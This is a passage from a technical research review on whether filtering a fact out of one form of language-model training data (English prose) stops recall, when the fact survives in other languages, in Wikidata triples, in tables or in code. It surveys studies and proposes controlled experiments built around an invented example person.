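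The substitute isn't as good as a real filter. An English film forum may well mention Tobias Meister, and a model that learned his name there would be counted as having transferred it from German. As a check, the researchers built a second set of questions from much-viewed articles, each missing from at least one language's Wikipedia. Transfer scores were similar (67.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro), but they don't show where the model learned the answers.

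Script strongly affected transfer. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese articles with Japanese questions to 100% for German articles with Indonesian questions, although the 100% rests on at most 16 questions. Facts transferred easily between languages in Latin script, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European languages but did as well as they did. One likely reason is that a name such as "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German, English and Indonesian, whereas in Japanese the model has to produce a different string of characters. An auditor of English answers would therefore have more reason to worry about a Polish article on Nora Velling than a Russian one.

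All these scores average over many pairs of languages, so none is specific to recall into English, but the results for Hindi give a hint. Facts from Hindi articles had an average transfer score of 78.6% into other languages, with the highest scores in Chinese and the Latin-script languages. Facts from other languages had a score of 59.6% into Hindi. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), which tests five languages, likewise found that transfer between two languages is often stronger in one direction. If Persian behaves like Hindi, facts left in Persian text would reach English more easily than English facts reached Persian, which is the direction SIFT measured.

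### Wrong answers to questions a model could answer

A model that answers an English question wrongly may still be able to recall the fact in English if given a hint. Goldman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with several hints, none of which contained the answer. With the question alone, its overall success was 34.5%. A general suggestion to use knowledge from other languages made almost no difference (35.3%), but naming the right language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%.

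Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, got similar gains with no outside information about the source by telling models to work through each question in another language before answering. On ECLeKTic, reasoning in the question's own language improved accuracy by 6 points, and going through English improved it by 9. The gain was 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language, which took about as much compute as reasoning in the original language. This method reached 53.1% accuracy, slightly above the 51.0% from telling the model to use the article's actual language.

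So an English test that asks each question once will overstate how well an English-only filter works. Someone who wants Velling's birthplace can tell the model that she is better known in Russia, or ask it to think in Russian first.

### Size and the fraction that crosses over

SIFT's model is small, but Goldman and colleagues measured transfer in seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, and a fivefold increase beyond that added only about 7 points. Overall success kept rising, mainly because the larger models recalled more facts in the original language.

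Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, argue that the transfer score mixes up how reliably a model recalls a fact with how equally it recalls that fact across languages. For example, if a model is unsure of a fact and gets it right in 30% of attempts in every language, only 30% of the attempts that succeed in German also succeed in English, so the transfer score is 30%. If the model becomes surer and gets the fact right 90% of the time in every language, the score rises to 90%, even though the model treated the languages equally in both cases.

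The paper's alternative is to ask every question ten times in the original language and ten times in each of the others. For question $i$, let $s_i$ be the share of correct answers in the original language and $t_i$ the average share in the others. The measure of transfer is the slope $m$ of a straight line fitted through zero, $t_i \approx m s_i$. A slope of 1 means the model recalls facts equally well in all the languages.

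On ECLeKTic, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model answered more questions correctly in the other languages, 25.4% against 18.0%, because it had learned more facts. Across 20 models, accuracy in the original language predicted accuracy in the others with an $R^2$ above 0.94. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that small models transfer better than people had assumed, that size helps less than expected, and that transfer has clearly improved over time.

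The slope is the more useful number for judging multilingual equality, but an auditor should care more about the total. If a larger model learns Velling's birthplace more firmly from the Russian article and the slope stays at 0.82, its answers in other languages become more reliable at the same rate.

The slope of 0.82 isn't directly comparable with SIFT's 31%. SIFT compares a model that has lost the Persian sentences with one that has them, while ECLeKTic compares one model's answers in different languages without removing anything. SIFT also pairs two languages with different scripts, whereas many of ECLeKTic's pairs share one. Model size probably contributes to the gap as well, but none of these studies both varied size and filtered the data.

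### Whether filtering English is enough

The argument for filtering only English text is that facts transfer poorly between languages, so a model trained only on non-English statements of a fact will rarely give it in English. SIFT supports the premise of poor transfer for a small model and for transfer from English into Persian, which uses a different script.

Its scores also give a rough measure of how well facts stated in Persian are recalled in English, which is the direction that matters for removal. The model trained on the full Persian corpus had seen Persian statements of all these facts, and it scored 52.6% on the English questions with hard distractors. The score was 54.2% with random sentences removed from the corpus and 51.6% with every sentence about the subjects removed. The Persian statements therefore added between 1 and 2.6 points to English recall, which could be chance.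 On the questions with random distractors, they added nothing. This is the best available evidence for the English-only filter, but it is weak because the English statements of the same facts were still in the training data.

Even if almost nothing transferred from Russian to English, the model could still give the fact in Russian. OLMo-7B, a mostly English model, had almost perfect recall in Russian of facts supported by more than 1,000 Russian documents.

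Anyone can ask the question in Russian and translate the reply. Models are good at the translation step. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in its original language, its overall success rate rose to 94.3%. Because Velling's birthplace can be recovered this way, a request to remove it from the model, and not only from its English answers, fails regardless of how well facts transfer between languages.

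The number of languages could also change the result. SIFT has one source language and one target, but a well-known fact may appear in thirty languages. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten remaining languages independently gave the model a 10% chance of answering in English. The chance that at least one of them worked would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Real languages wouldn't be independent, since a name that is hard to connect with its English form in Russian is probably hard in Ukrainian too, and that would lower the figure. But statements in related languages might also reinforce each other. Nobody seems to have measured either effect by filtering.

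Later training can also weaken the barrier. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a gap between languages on general knowledge, a Harry Potter quiz and questions about TOFU's invented authors. Fine-tuning on text that mixes several languages reduced the gap, even when the text came from an unrelated source. A filtered model might therefore fail to name Gdynia in English during an audit, then name it after a customer fine-tunes the model on mixed-language text that never mentions Velling.

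An English-only filter makes the most sense when the model is small, the fact is stated only rarely in other languages and always in non-Latin scripts, and the goal is limited to ordinary English questions. Otherwise, the auditor should filter the other languages too.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have filtered the English statements of chosen facts, left the translations in and then tested recall in English. It would need at least four models, all with the same architecture and the same amount of training:

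| English statements | Russian statements | What the model's English answers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Recall with nothing removed |
| Removed | Kept | Recall after an English-only filter |
| Removed | Removed | The floor, from a true reference model |
| Kept, with other English text removed | Kept | The effect of losing text |

SIFT lacks a model trained without either set of statements. Such a model would know both languages but neither version of the facts, so its score would measure how much good guessing can achieve.

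Using invented people, as in TOFU, would make the filtering reliable. The experimenters could then include five Russian statements about one person and five thousand about another, or spread the same number over ten languages. Some of the people should also appear in English texts that leave out the fact, since SIFT's neutral sentences gave contradictory results. Adding statements in Polish or Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, would separate the effect of script from that of language.

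Experiments should also consider the order of training, because SIFT's model learned all its English before Persian, whereas developers usually mix languages from the start. A model trained on "Nora Velling" and "Нора Веллинг" in the same weeks may or may not connect them more easily. The English test should include hard distractors, free answers and prompts that name Russian as the source, and it should cover two or more model sizes. Testing one small model with a single English prompt would repeat the conditions under which an English-only filter looks most effective.

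## Recall in prose of facts seen only as knowledge-base triples

Suppose the filter has now removed both the English and the Russian article about Nora Velling, but the training data still includes a copy of Wikidata with the triple (Nora Velling, place of birth, Gdynia). Users ask questions in prose, so the auditor needs to know whether a model that has seen her birthplace only as a triple can answer "Where was Nora Velling born?"

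A language model can probably recall in prose a fact it has seen only as a triple, provided that it has been trained to answer questions and has seen the triple often enough. The most direct tests used T5 and LLaMA-2, which are old and weak by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how much a current model would recall. The tests still address the auditor's question, because the researchers trained the models on triples and then asked them questions in English. However, the researchers wanted to add knowledge to the models, and they didn't first remove the same facts from the models' earlier training text.

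### How a triple becomes training text

Before training, someone has to replace the codes in a Wikidata dump with names and choose a layout. Researchers have used several, shown here with Velling's birthplace:

| Layout | Training text | Text to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | Subject: Nora Velling. Relation: place of birth. Object: | Gdynia |
| Names with commas | Nora Velling, place of birth, (blank) | Gdynia |
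| Sentence from a template | Nora Velling was born in (blank) | Gdynia |
| Sentence written by a language model | Born in (blank) in 1961, Nora Velling is a novelist. | Gdynia |

The first two layouts have no verb and always express a given relation with the same database label. With labelled fields, the word just before the answer is always "Object:", whether the answer is a birthplace, an architect or a currency. Sentences written by a language model vary in wording and often state several facts at once.

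A developer who adds a dump to a training corpus would normally train the model to predict every word of every line, including any codes not replaced with names. The two studies that trained on triples used English names and had the model predict only a missing subject or object. They don't show whether a model could learn the birthplace from a dump that still contains codes.

### T5 trained on triples and on sentences

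Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SKILL*, compared training on triples with training on sentences that state the same facts. They started with T5, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks, in sizes of about 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion weights. They trained one copy of each size further on 35.7 million Wikidata triples, and another on 15.6 million sentences that a language model had written from the same triples. In each example they blanked out the subject or the object, never the relation. Half the training mix was ordinary web text, to protect the model's general English, and they trained a control copy on web text alone.

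A sentence in this collection covers 2.3 triples on average, so the models had to fill in each fact about equally often in both formats. For the two smaller models, that was about seven times. The largest model trained for a fifth as many steps, so it would have filled in each fact once or twice.

The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on the training part of each question set and tested it on the rest, with no text to consult. These are the percentages of answers from the largest model that matched the right answer exactly:

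| Question set | Original T5 | More web text | Triples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| WikiHop | 24.8 | 22.2 | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| TriviaQA, likely answerable from Wikidata | 53.1 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| TriviaQA, all questions | 42.2 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| Natural Questions, likely answerable from Wikidata | 43.7 | 40.3 | 44.4 | 44.2 |
| Natural Questions, all questions | 32.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 32.6 |

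Training on triples worked at least as well as training on sentences for almost every test set. The advantage was clearest on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, where Wikidata triples directly answer most of the questions. WikiHop's questions were also generated from such triples, so their wording may have favoured the triple-trained model. The Wikidata subset of Natural Questions has only 462 test questions, too few for a difference of a point or two to be meaningful.

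The gains over the original T5 are small, at most 2.9 points. Many of these facts were probably already in T5's web text, so a triple could only add to a fact the model partly knew, and the largest model saw each triple very few times. The small gains therefore don't show that the model failed to use what it learned from triples.

Moiseev and colleagues report that the gains grow with model size. They compare against a copy of T5 trained on more web text, which at the largest size did worse than the original T5. The gain over the better of these two models at each size still rises on FreebaseQA, from 0.1 to 1.3 to 2.2 points, but stays at around half a point on the Wikidata subset of Natural Questions.

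A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative for the auditor. The researchers trained the 800-million-weight model on WikiMovies, a knowledge base of only 134,741 triples about films, going through it about 380 times. They tested it on MetaQA, a set of questions built from the same knowledge base:

| Questions | Original T5 | More web text | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One triple needed ("What films does Paresh Rawal appear in?") | 24.5 | 23.5 | 71.5 |
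| Two triples needed | 32.7 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Three triples needed | 42.3 | 39.7 | 43.4 |

All three copies had the same fine-tuning on 96,106 one-triple questions, so the gain of about 48 points over the web-text copy must come from the triples. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a fact as a triple and use it to answer an English question. Performance hardly improved on questions that needed two or three triples, which suggests that the model could recall single facts but rarely combine them.

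The experiment's weak point is its use of 380 repetitions. A developer might include a Wikidata dump only once, though pieces of Wikidata also appear on many websites. The experiment doesn't show how recall changes between two and 380 repetitions.

### Forty-six million triples

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, tried this with a much larger share of Wikidata. They kept 46 million triples from a January 2022 snapshot, with 10.5 million different subjects and objects and 2,157 relations. They wrote the triples as labelled fields and continued training two sizes of T5 and two of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on them. To save time, they used 30% of the triples in each pass, favouring those the model still got wrong.

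They first tested recall in the training layout on 10,000 of the triples. LLaMA-2-13B scored 81.64% on F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and T5-large scored 63.07%. All the models did worse on rare subjects and relations than on common ones. Velling is a minor novelist, so her triple would be among the harder ones to learn.

For questions in English, the researchers used PopQA, a set introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). It turns about 14,000 Wikidata triples into questions such as "Who is the author of *Binary*?", many about obscure subjects. He and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without triple training on 11,400 of the question-answer pairs and tested them on the other 2,900. They show the scores only as curves and describe the gain from triple training as "sizable". The models that recalled more of PopQA's facts in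 triple form generally also answered more of its questions correctly.

The fine-tuning makes the result harder to interpret. PopQA has 16 relation types and one hand-written question template for each, so the models trained on about 700 questions per template and then answered test questions with the same wording. This fine-tuning taught them which relation each template expresses and what a typical answer looks like. But the models without triple training had the same fine-tuning, so it can't explain the gain alone.

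The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. One is that the model got better at guessing, because training on 46 million triples also teaches it a lot about which people are authors and which towns are in Poland. A reference model trained on the same triples, minus those behind the 2,900 test questions, would show how much of the gain comes from guessing, but the researchers didn't train one.

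The models may also have learned some of the answers from prose, because He and colleagues kept only subjects with a Wikipedia page, and models of this kind usually train on Wikipedia. In the later published version, *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that they chose older models and obscure facts to limit this problem. These choices reduce prior knowledge but, unlike using invented people, don't remove it.

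He and colleagues ran two further tests that affect which questions an auditor should ask. The first used 1,050 triples whose reverse was not in the training data. As training went on, the models got better at recalling the original triples but barely improved when asked for the subject given the object. A model trained on Velling's triple might therefore name Gdynia as her birthplace but not name her when asked which novelists come from Gdynia. The second tested facts that follow from two triples, for example that someone born in Gdynia was born in Poland. Training on triples helped here at first, but learning more of them eventually brought no further gain. Deleting every statement of Velling's country of birth would therefore not be enough if her birthplace stayed in the training data.

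### Asking without any practice

Both studies gave the models practice questions before the test. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, measured what happens without them, and they happened to use birthplaces. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in blanks, on 100,000 Wikidata birthplaces in the form "S was born in O". They added 100,000 statements of the form "S died in O", so that the model couldn't succeed just by linking a person to a single place. It memorised 98% of the statements. Then they changed the wording:

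| Wording of the request | Correct without practice |
|---|---|
| As in training | 98% |
| As in training, with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| As a question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Wordings least like the training sentence | 3–13% |

The model could answer only about a third of the questions about birthplaces it had memorised almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on 5 to 50 examples in the new wording, it did well on wordings close to the original, and after 500 examples it scored 90% on the hardest wording. Fine-tuning worked because the model already had general training in English. A copy without that training scored only 1–4% on the least similar wordings, even after 500 examples.

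This study used template sentences, and the model chose its answers from a fixed list of Wikidata entities instead of writing them. A triple resembles a question even less than "S was born in O" does, so a small model trained only on triples would probably do worse without practice.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

When a model recalls a birthplace in one wording but not in another, it may have learned the fact too weakly, or learned it well but be unable to retrieve it from the second wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

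They used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 of the pairs as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy trained on the same pairs in five forms, including a question, a command and the label form "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies trained on the other 1,000 pairs, with identical text in identical order and every fact written as a statement. The model saw each of these facts about eleven times. The researchers tested 300 of them and averaged the results over eight runs:

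| Request for a second-stage fact | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |

The two copies had learned the new facts equally well (first row). But when the request was the list item "- Capital of X:", one copy never produced the capital and the other did 97.7% of the time. Since the second stage was the same for both, the difference must come from what each had practised before seeing any of these facts. The copy that failed still scored 0.000 on the list item after four times as many training steps on the facts.

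However, the list item differs from the practised "Capital of A:" only by a dash, so it is not an entirely new form. Practice helped much less with the last two rows of the table, which share no pair of consecutive words with any practised form. So practice carries over very well to new facts, but only partly to new wordings.

Training on currencies instead of capitals in the first stage still raised the list score to 0.900, and training on capitals with every answer wrong raised it to 0.639. In the second stage, writing 5% of the facts in the five forms and the rest as statements raised the score on facts that had appeared only as statements from 0.000 to 0.381. Writing 20% in the five forms raised it to 0.744.

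### The hidden state just before the answer

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's hidden state (the vector that a layer computes) at the last word of the request. This state feeds directly into the prediction of the answer. At an early layer, the researchers replaced the vector for "- Capital of X:" with the corresponding one for "The capital of X is". In the copy trained only on statements, this change alone raised recall from 0.000 to 0.963. When they made the reverse swap, recall of the same facts from the ordinary statement fell from 0.997 to 0.023.

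Inserting a vector from a request about a different country worked almost as well (0.951), as did one from a request about a currency (0.946), so the inserted vector didn't supply the answer. A random vector of the same size did nothing. The model therefore already had the capitals stored, and the end of the request determined whether it could produce them. Changing only the ending to "- Capital of X is" worked about as well as inserting a vector (0.948).

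The hidden state also matters during training. In another experiment, the researchers trained on the same statements but shifted this state at each answer towards those of other request forms, then removed the shift before testing. Recall from "The capital of X:" rose from 0.024 to 0.943, while a random shift of the same size gave 0.100.

### How far this applies to triples

The experiment trained a model on sentences and tested it on a form that looks like a database entry. In Velling's case, the model would be trained on a database entry and tested on a sentence. If the same mechanism applies, a model trained only on lines ending in "Object:" might fail on "Nora Velling was born in", because the word just before the answer is different. It might do better on a question followed by "Answer:", the layout that He and colleagues used for LLaMA-2, because this also ends in a colon. None of these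 papers tests either prediction directly.

Models also differ greatly in how much relevant training they have already had. When stage one contained only statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list item, while the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.048. Jang and colleagues expect that larger models, other training data and instruction tuning would change the size of the effect. Current chat models have been trained on a huge number of questions, so a complete failure like Pythia's seems unlikely.

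The overlap between Wikidata and ordinary articles is another reason to expect a real model to recall facts from triples. Millions of people and places appear in both, so a model trained on both sees the same birthplaces as triples and as sentences. This resembles the condition in which some of the facts appeared in several forms and the rest benefited. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) describes a similar result from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in which mixing question-answer pairs about some people into a model's main training helped it answer questions about others for whom it had seen no such pairs. If triples behave the same way, the model learns how to retrieve Velling's birthplace from examples about other people, and no filter aimed at her can prevent that.

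### Which formats teach a fact best

Zhao and colleagues compared training formats in much larger models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. They fine-tuned almost 700 models on facts about real and invented subjects, with each fact in one of several formats, and gave every model six kinds of test. They kept the amount of text per fact about the same and used only test questions that the model could reliably answer when given the information.

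Models generally did best when the test resembled the training text, but training on question-answer pairs worked well for almost every test. It even beat training on Wikipedia-style articles when the task was to fill a gap in such an article. Training on articles gave low scores throughout, especially on direct questions. In a separate trial, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, and it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

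None of the formats was a triple. Like a question-answer pair, a triple isolates one fact and puts the object at the end, so a model may well learn a fact better from a triple than from a long article. If so, an auditor who deletes the article on Velling but leaves the triple has removed the less effective source. But recall also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, and a Wikidata dump contains tens of millions. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, so a model might recall Velling's birthplace but not her birth year.

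### When the model fails to answer in prose

If the model doesn't give Velling's birthplace when asked, it may still have learned the triple. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the score was 0.000 on one request form and 0.995 on another. The first check is therefore to prompt the model in the layout of the dump, with "Subject: Nora Velling. Relation: place of birth. Object:", and in any other layout the developer used.

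For the second check, the auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on questions and answers about the birthplaces of a few hundred other people, then asks about Velling again. If the copy now answers "Gdynia" and a reference model fine-tuned on the same examples doesn't, the fact was already in the model, because the examples never mentioned her. Heinzerling and Inui needed at most 500 examples for this in a small model. As with mixed-language text, a customer could unintentionally bring the birthplace back by fine-tuning on ordinary biographical questions.

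## Recall in prose of facts seen only in tables or code

After both articles and the triple are removed, Nora Velling's birthplace still appears in the table row and the Python dictionary. There is no direct evidence on whether a model could learn it from either and then state it in prose. Researchers have instead measured how well models recite tables and how code in the training data affects factual knowledge on average.

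### How tables and code connect a name to a value

A language model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it in the same passage. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained their models on passages of 4,096 tokens. If a table row takes about 15 tokens, a column heading two hundred rows above Velling's is about 3,000 tokens away. When the file starts at a random point in a passage, the heading and her row are in the same passage only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the model trains on "Velling, Nora; 1961; Gdynia" with nothing to mark Gdynia as a birthplace. It could learn that she is connected to the town without learning whether she was born, lived or died there.

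The order of the columns also matters. A table means the same thing in any column order, as Gorla and Puduppully (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, but a model processes it from left to right. A copy with the town first therefore trains the model to predict Velling from Gdynia, while the auditor's question asks for Gdynia given Velling.

The layout used to convert a table to text can strengthen or weaken the link between a value and its column name. *Tab-MIA* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) presents the same tables in six layouts. The comma-separated layout gives the column names once, at the top. JSON, a common data format similar to a Python dictionary, repeats them beside every value. Another layout is almost prose ("Name is Alice. Age is 30.").

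Code varies even more:

| Place in the code | Text | What connects Velling to Gdynia |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | `# Nora Velling was born in Gdynia` | An English sentence |
| Dictionary | `{"name": "Nora Velling", "birthplace": "Gdynia"}` | A key just before the value |
| Variable name | `velling_birthplace = "Gdynia"` | Words joined into one name, without "Nora" |
| Test case | `assert birthplace("Nora Velling") == "Gdynia"` | The name of a function |
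| Two lists | `authors[41] = "Nora Velling"` and, further down, `towns[41] = "Gdynia"` | A shared number |

The comment is prose inside a program, so a model should learn from it much as it would from an article. The two lists should be the hardest to learn from, because the model has to match positions across many lines. The dictionary is close to a triple, and the main doubt is whether an English question would retrieve what the model learned from it, as with the request forms that Jang and colleagues tested. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It followed 230 facts through training and found that a fact acquired on one task often failed to transfer to others.

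### Reciting tables word for word

Models can memorize tables. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) distinguishes three things a model might take from a table. Knowledge means facts about the dataset, such as its column names. Learning means picking up statistical patterns, so that the model can predict one value from the others. Memorization means reproducing particular entries that nobody could work out from the patterns.

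A longer follow-up by Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), also titled *Elephants Never Forget*, used four tests of memorization. In the header test, the model gets the first rows of the file and must continue it exactly. In the row completion test, it gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and must produce the next one. In the feature completion test, it gets a whole row except for one nearly unique value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and must supply that value. In the first token test, it must produce only the first token of the next row.

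The results for GPT-4 fell into clear groups:

| Dataset | Column names | First rows | Random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers, Diabetes, Wine, Iris flowers | yes | yes | yes |
| Adult (US census incomes), California Housing | yes | yes | no |
| FICO (credit data behind a registration form) | yes | no | no |
| Four datasets not freely available before 2022 | no | no | no |

GPT-4 could consistently generate all of the Iris and Wine datasets. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse, and five open models, from OLMo-7B to Llama 3.1 405B, mostly recited only the opening rows, except on Iris. Bordt and colleagues note that opening rows often appear in notebooks, documents that combine code with its output, so a model may have trained on them many more times than on the rest of the table. The row on Velling would get this extra repetition only if it were near the top of the file.

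A positive result on these tests is strong evidence, because a model can't guess a random row exactly, but a negative result proves little, since a different prompt might still get the model to produce the row. For example, GPT-4 replied in an ordinary chat that it didn't know the column names of the FICO data, but gave them after it was shown examples of the same task on other datasets.

### Reciting a row and answering a question about it

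None of the four tests uses a question in English. A model could produce the row "Velling, Nora; 1961; Gdynia; novelist" when given the row above it and still be unable to answer a question about where she was born. The feature completion test is closer to such a question because it uses a single row, but when the name is the missing value, the model has to identify the person from the other details. An auditor can instead give the name, year and occupation and leave the town blank.

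Recall sometimes works outside the original file. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty days of a financial series and asked for the next day's value. For the NASDAQ share index, its typical error was 0.07% in 2020 and 1.30% in 2022, after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% in 2022. An error of 0.07% is far too small for a forecast, so the model had probably memorised the series. But the prompt was still a list of numbers, and index values appear in many places.

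A model can also fill in a cell correctly by learning the table's patterns. GPT-3.5 couldn't recite random rows from the California Housing data, but it invented rows whose columns were related in much the same way as in the real data. Gorla and Puduppully found something similar with Tabula-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3-8B trained further on about four million tables. A copy of Llama trained on general instructions and no tables reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy at predicting categories.

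They also searched Tabula-8B's training tables for the benchmark rows on which it did best. The test rows from a dataset on women in the US labour force, on which it scored 99.6%, appeared there verbatim. They warn that the same records can recur under different column names, which ordinary deduplication misses. An auditor who deletes one table with Velling in it should therefore also search for her row under headings such as "city" or "origin".

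### Later tests on tables

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) repeated the recitation tests on newer open models. None of the six models, which included GPT-OSS and Qwen-32B, completed any of 250 rows of Adult, and the best completed 12 of 250 on Titanic. The researchers then used multiple-choice tests, in which the model either filled in missing cells from five options or picked the one real row out of five. These tests showed signs of earlier exposure to four of eight public datasets, including Adult and Titanic, and the signs were generally stronger in larger models.

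Their threshold was low, because a model only had to beat random guessing. On the Titanic dataset, the models still did fairly well after the researchers shuffled each column separately, which breaks the link between passengers and their details. Part of the score therefore came from knowing which values are common, but this can't explain all of it, because the models also beat baselines that used those frequencies. A test for Velling would need hard distractors, such as other Polish towns of similar size.

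German and colleagues controlled which tables the models saw. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on half of a set of tables and then tried to identify that half from the models' predictions. After three passes over short Wikipedia tables, the method separated the two halves with an AUROC of up to 97.7%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On the Adult dataset, the best score was 71.5%. The method still worked to some extent when the test used a different layout from training, which is evidence of transfer between table formats. However, the auditor must already have the table to run the test, and detecting that a model was trained on a row doesn't show that the model can produce a fact from it.

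These are all small or medium-sized open models. No equivalent test on the frontier models of 2026 turned up in the literature. Memorization tends to rise with model size, so the older results may well understate what current models retain.

### Training on tables, then asking in prose

Min, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Table-to-Text Methods on Augmenting LLM-based Question Answering*, came closest to the auditor's question. They took 170 technical documents about communications products, in which tables made up about 18% of the words, and converted the tables into text in four ways. They trained models on each version together with the documents' ordinary prose, then on 8,500 practice questions, and tested them on 500 others. GPT-4 and three human judges scored the answers from 0 to 5:

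| Tables in the training text | OPT-1.3B, GPT-4's score | OPT-1.3B, human score | Llama-2-13B, GPT-4's score | Llama-2-13B, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as tables (Markdown) | 1.74 | 2.05 | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| Sentences from templates | 1.81 | 2.04 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Sentences from a small language model | 2.33 | 2.12 | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| Sentences from ChatGPT | 2.57 | 2.18 | 3.30 | 3.19 |

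ChatGPT's sentences worked best for both models, though the difference was much smaller according to the human judges than according to GPT-4. This is probably because ChatGPT tended to repeat the product's name next to each property, where the templates often wrote "it", and because its version contained almost three times as many technical terms as the Markdown one. The repeated names fit the argument about distant headings, since they put the subject back beside the object.

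The answers drew on both tables and prose, and no model was trained without the tables, so a score of 3.06 could come largely from the surrounding text. The experiment shows that the form of a table affects what a model learns from it, but not how many facts a model can learn from a table alone.

The same problem affects the work of Niklaus and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite web pages as tables and trained small models on an equal mix of those tables and ordinary web text. Average scores on 12 benchmarks reached 14.83, against 13.77 for the best ordinary web dataset, so tables are clearly useful training text. But each table came with a question and answer about its contents, and the ordinary text came from the same web collection as the pages rewritten as tables, so nobody can tell whether a given answer was learned from a table.

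### Code and factual knowledge

The controlled experiments on code measure average task performance. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models of 374 million weights from scratch on English web text and public code. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the English with code. In another, they kept all 132 billion tokens of English and added as much as 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five copies of each model from different random starting points.

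More code improved arithmetic and tasks with formal output, but in both series it lowered scores on a set of general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has. The drop in the second series is more surprising, because those models had lost no English text. Petty and colleagues suspect that a smaller share of English weakens the model's handling of language. They also report that Aryabumi and colleagues, working the same year with models of up to about 2.8 billion weights, found a similar decline in world knowledge as the share of code grew. Longpre and colleagues found instead that removing code made question answering worse, but they didn't hold the amount of training data constant.

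Models may still learn facts from code despite the decline. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and adding code teaches the model 50 of the answers, perhaps including Velling's birthplace, but makes it forget 300 others. The score then falls by 2.5 points. A rise in the average would be just as ambiguous, since code might improve the model's reasoning without supplying any answers. Programs also rarely state facts such as how many legs a horse has. They are more likely to contain lists of countries, currencies or staff, which such a test barely covers.

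Petty and colleagues also left the comments in the code, so even a fact learned from the code files might have come from an English sentence in a comment. To find out where a model learned a fact, researchers have to control where each fact appears in the training data.

### An experiment with planted facts

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that plants facts only in tables, JSON or code and then asks for them in prose. Two studies have useful designs. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trains models on a task in only one form (prose, graph or code) and tests them on all three, but it teaches procedures rather than facts. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (2025) inserts each random string 8,192 times into one style of text and asks for it in another.

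Tabula-8B allows an easy first check because its weights and training tables are public. A researcher could pick facts from those tables and ask both Tabula-8B and the original Llama 3-8B about them in English. If Tabula-8B did better than Llama 3-8B on these facts but not on similar facts missing from its tables, the tables would be the likely source. A failure would be only weak evidence that models can't recall table facts in prose, because Tabula-8B was trained to classify rows.

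A proper test needs invented people, with birthplaces drawn at random from, say, 200 real towns so that names give no clue. Each group of 1,000 people would have its birthplaces in one format:

| Group | Where the birthplace appears |
|---|---|
| Prose | Ordinary sentences |
| Table, heading nearby | Short tables with the heading in the same passage |
| Table, heading far away | Rows in passages that lack the heading |
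| JSON | A labelled value beside each name |
| Code | Assignments and test cases, with no comments |
| Never stated | Nowhere; the name appears only in unrelated text |

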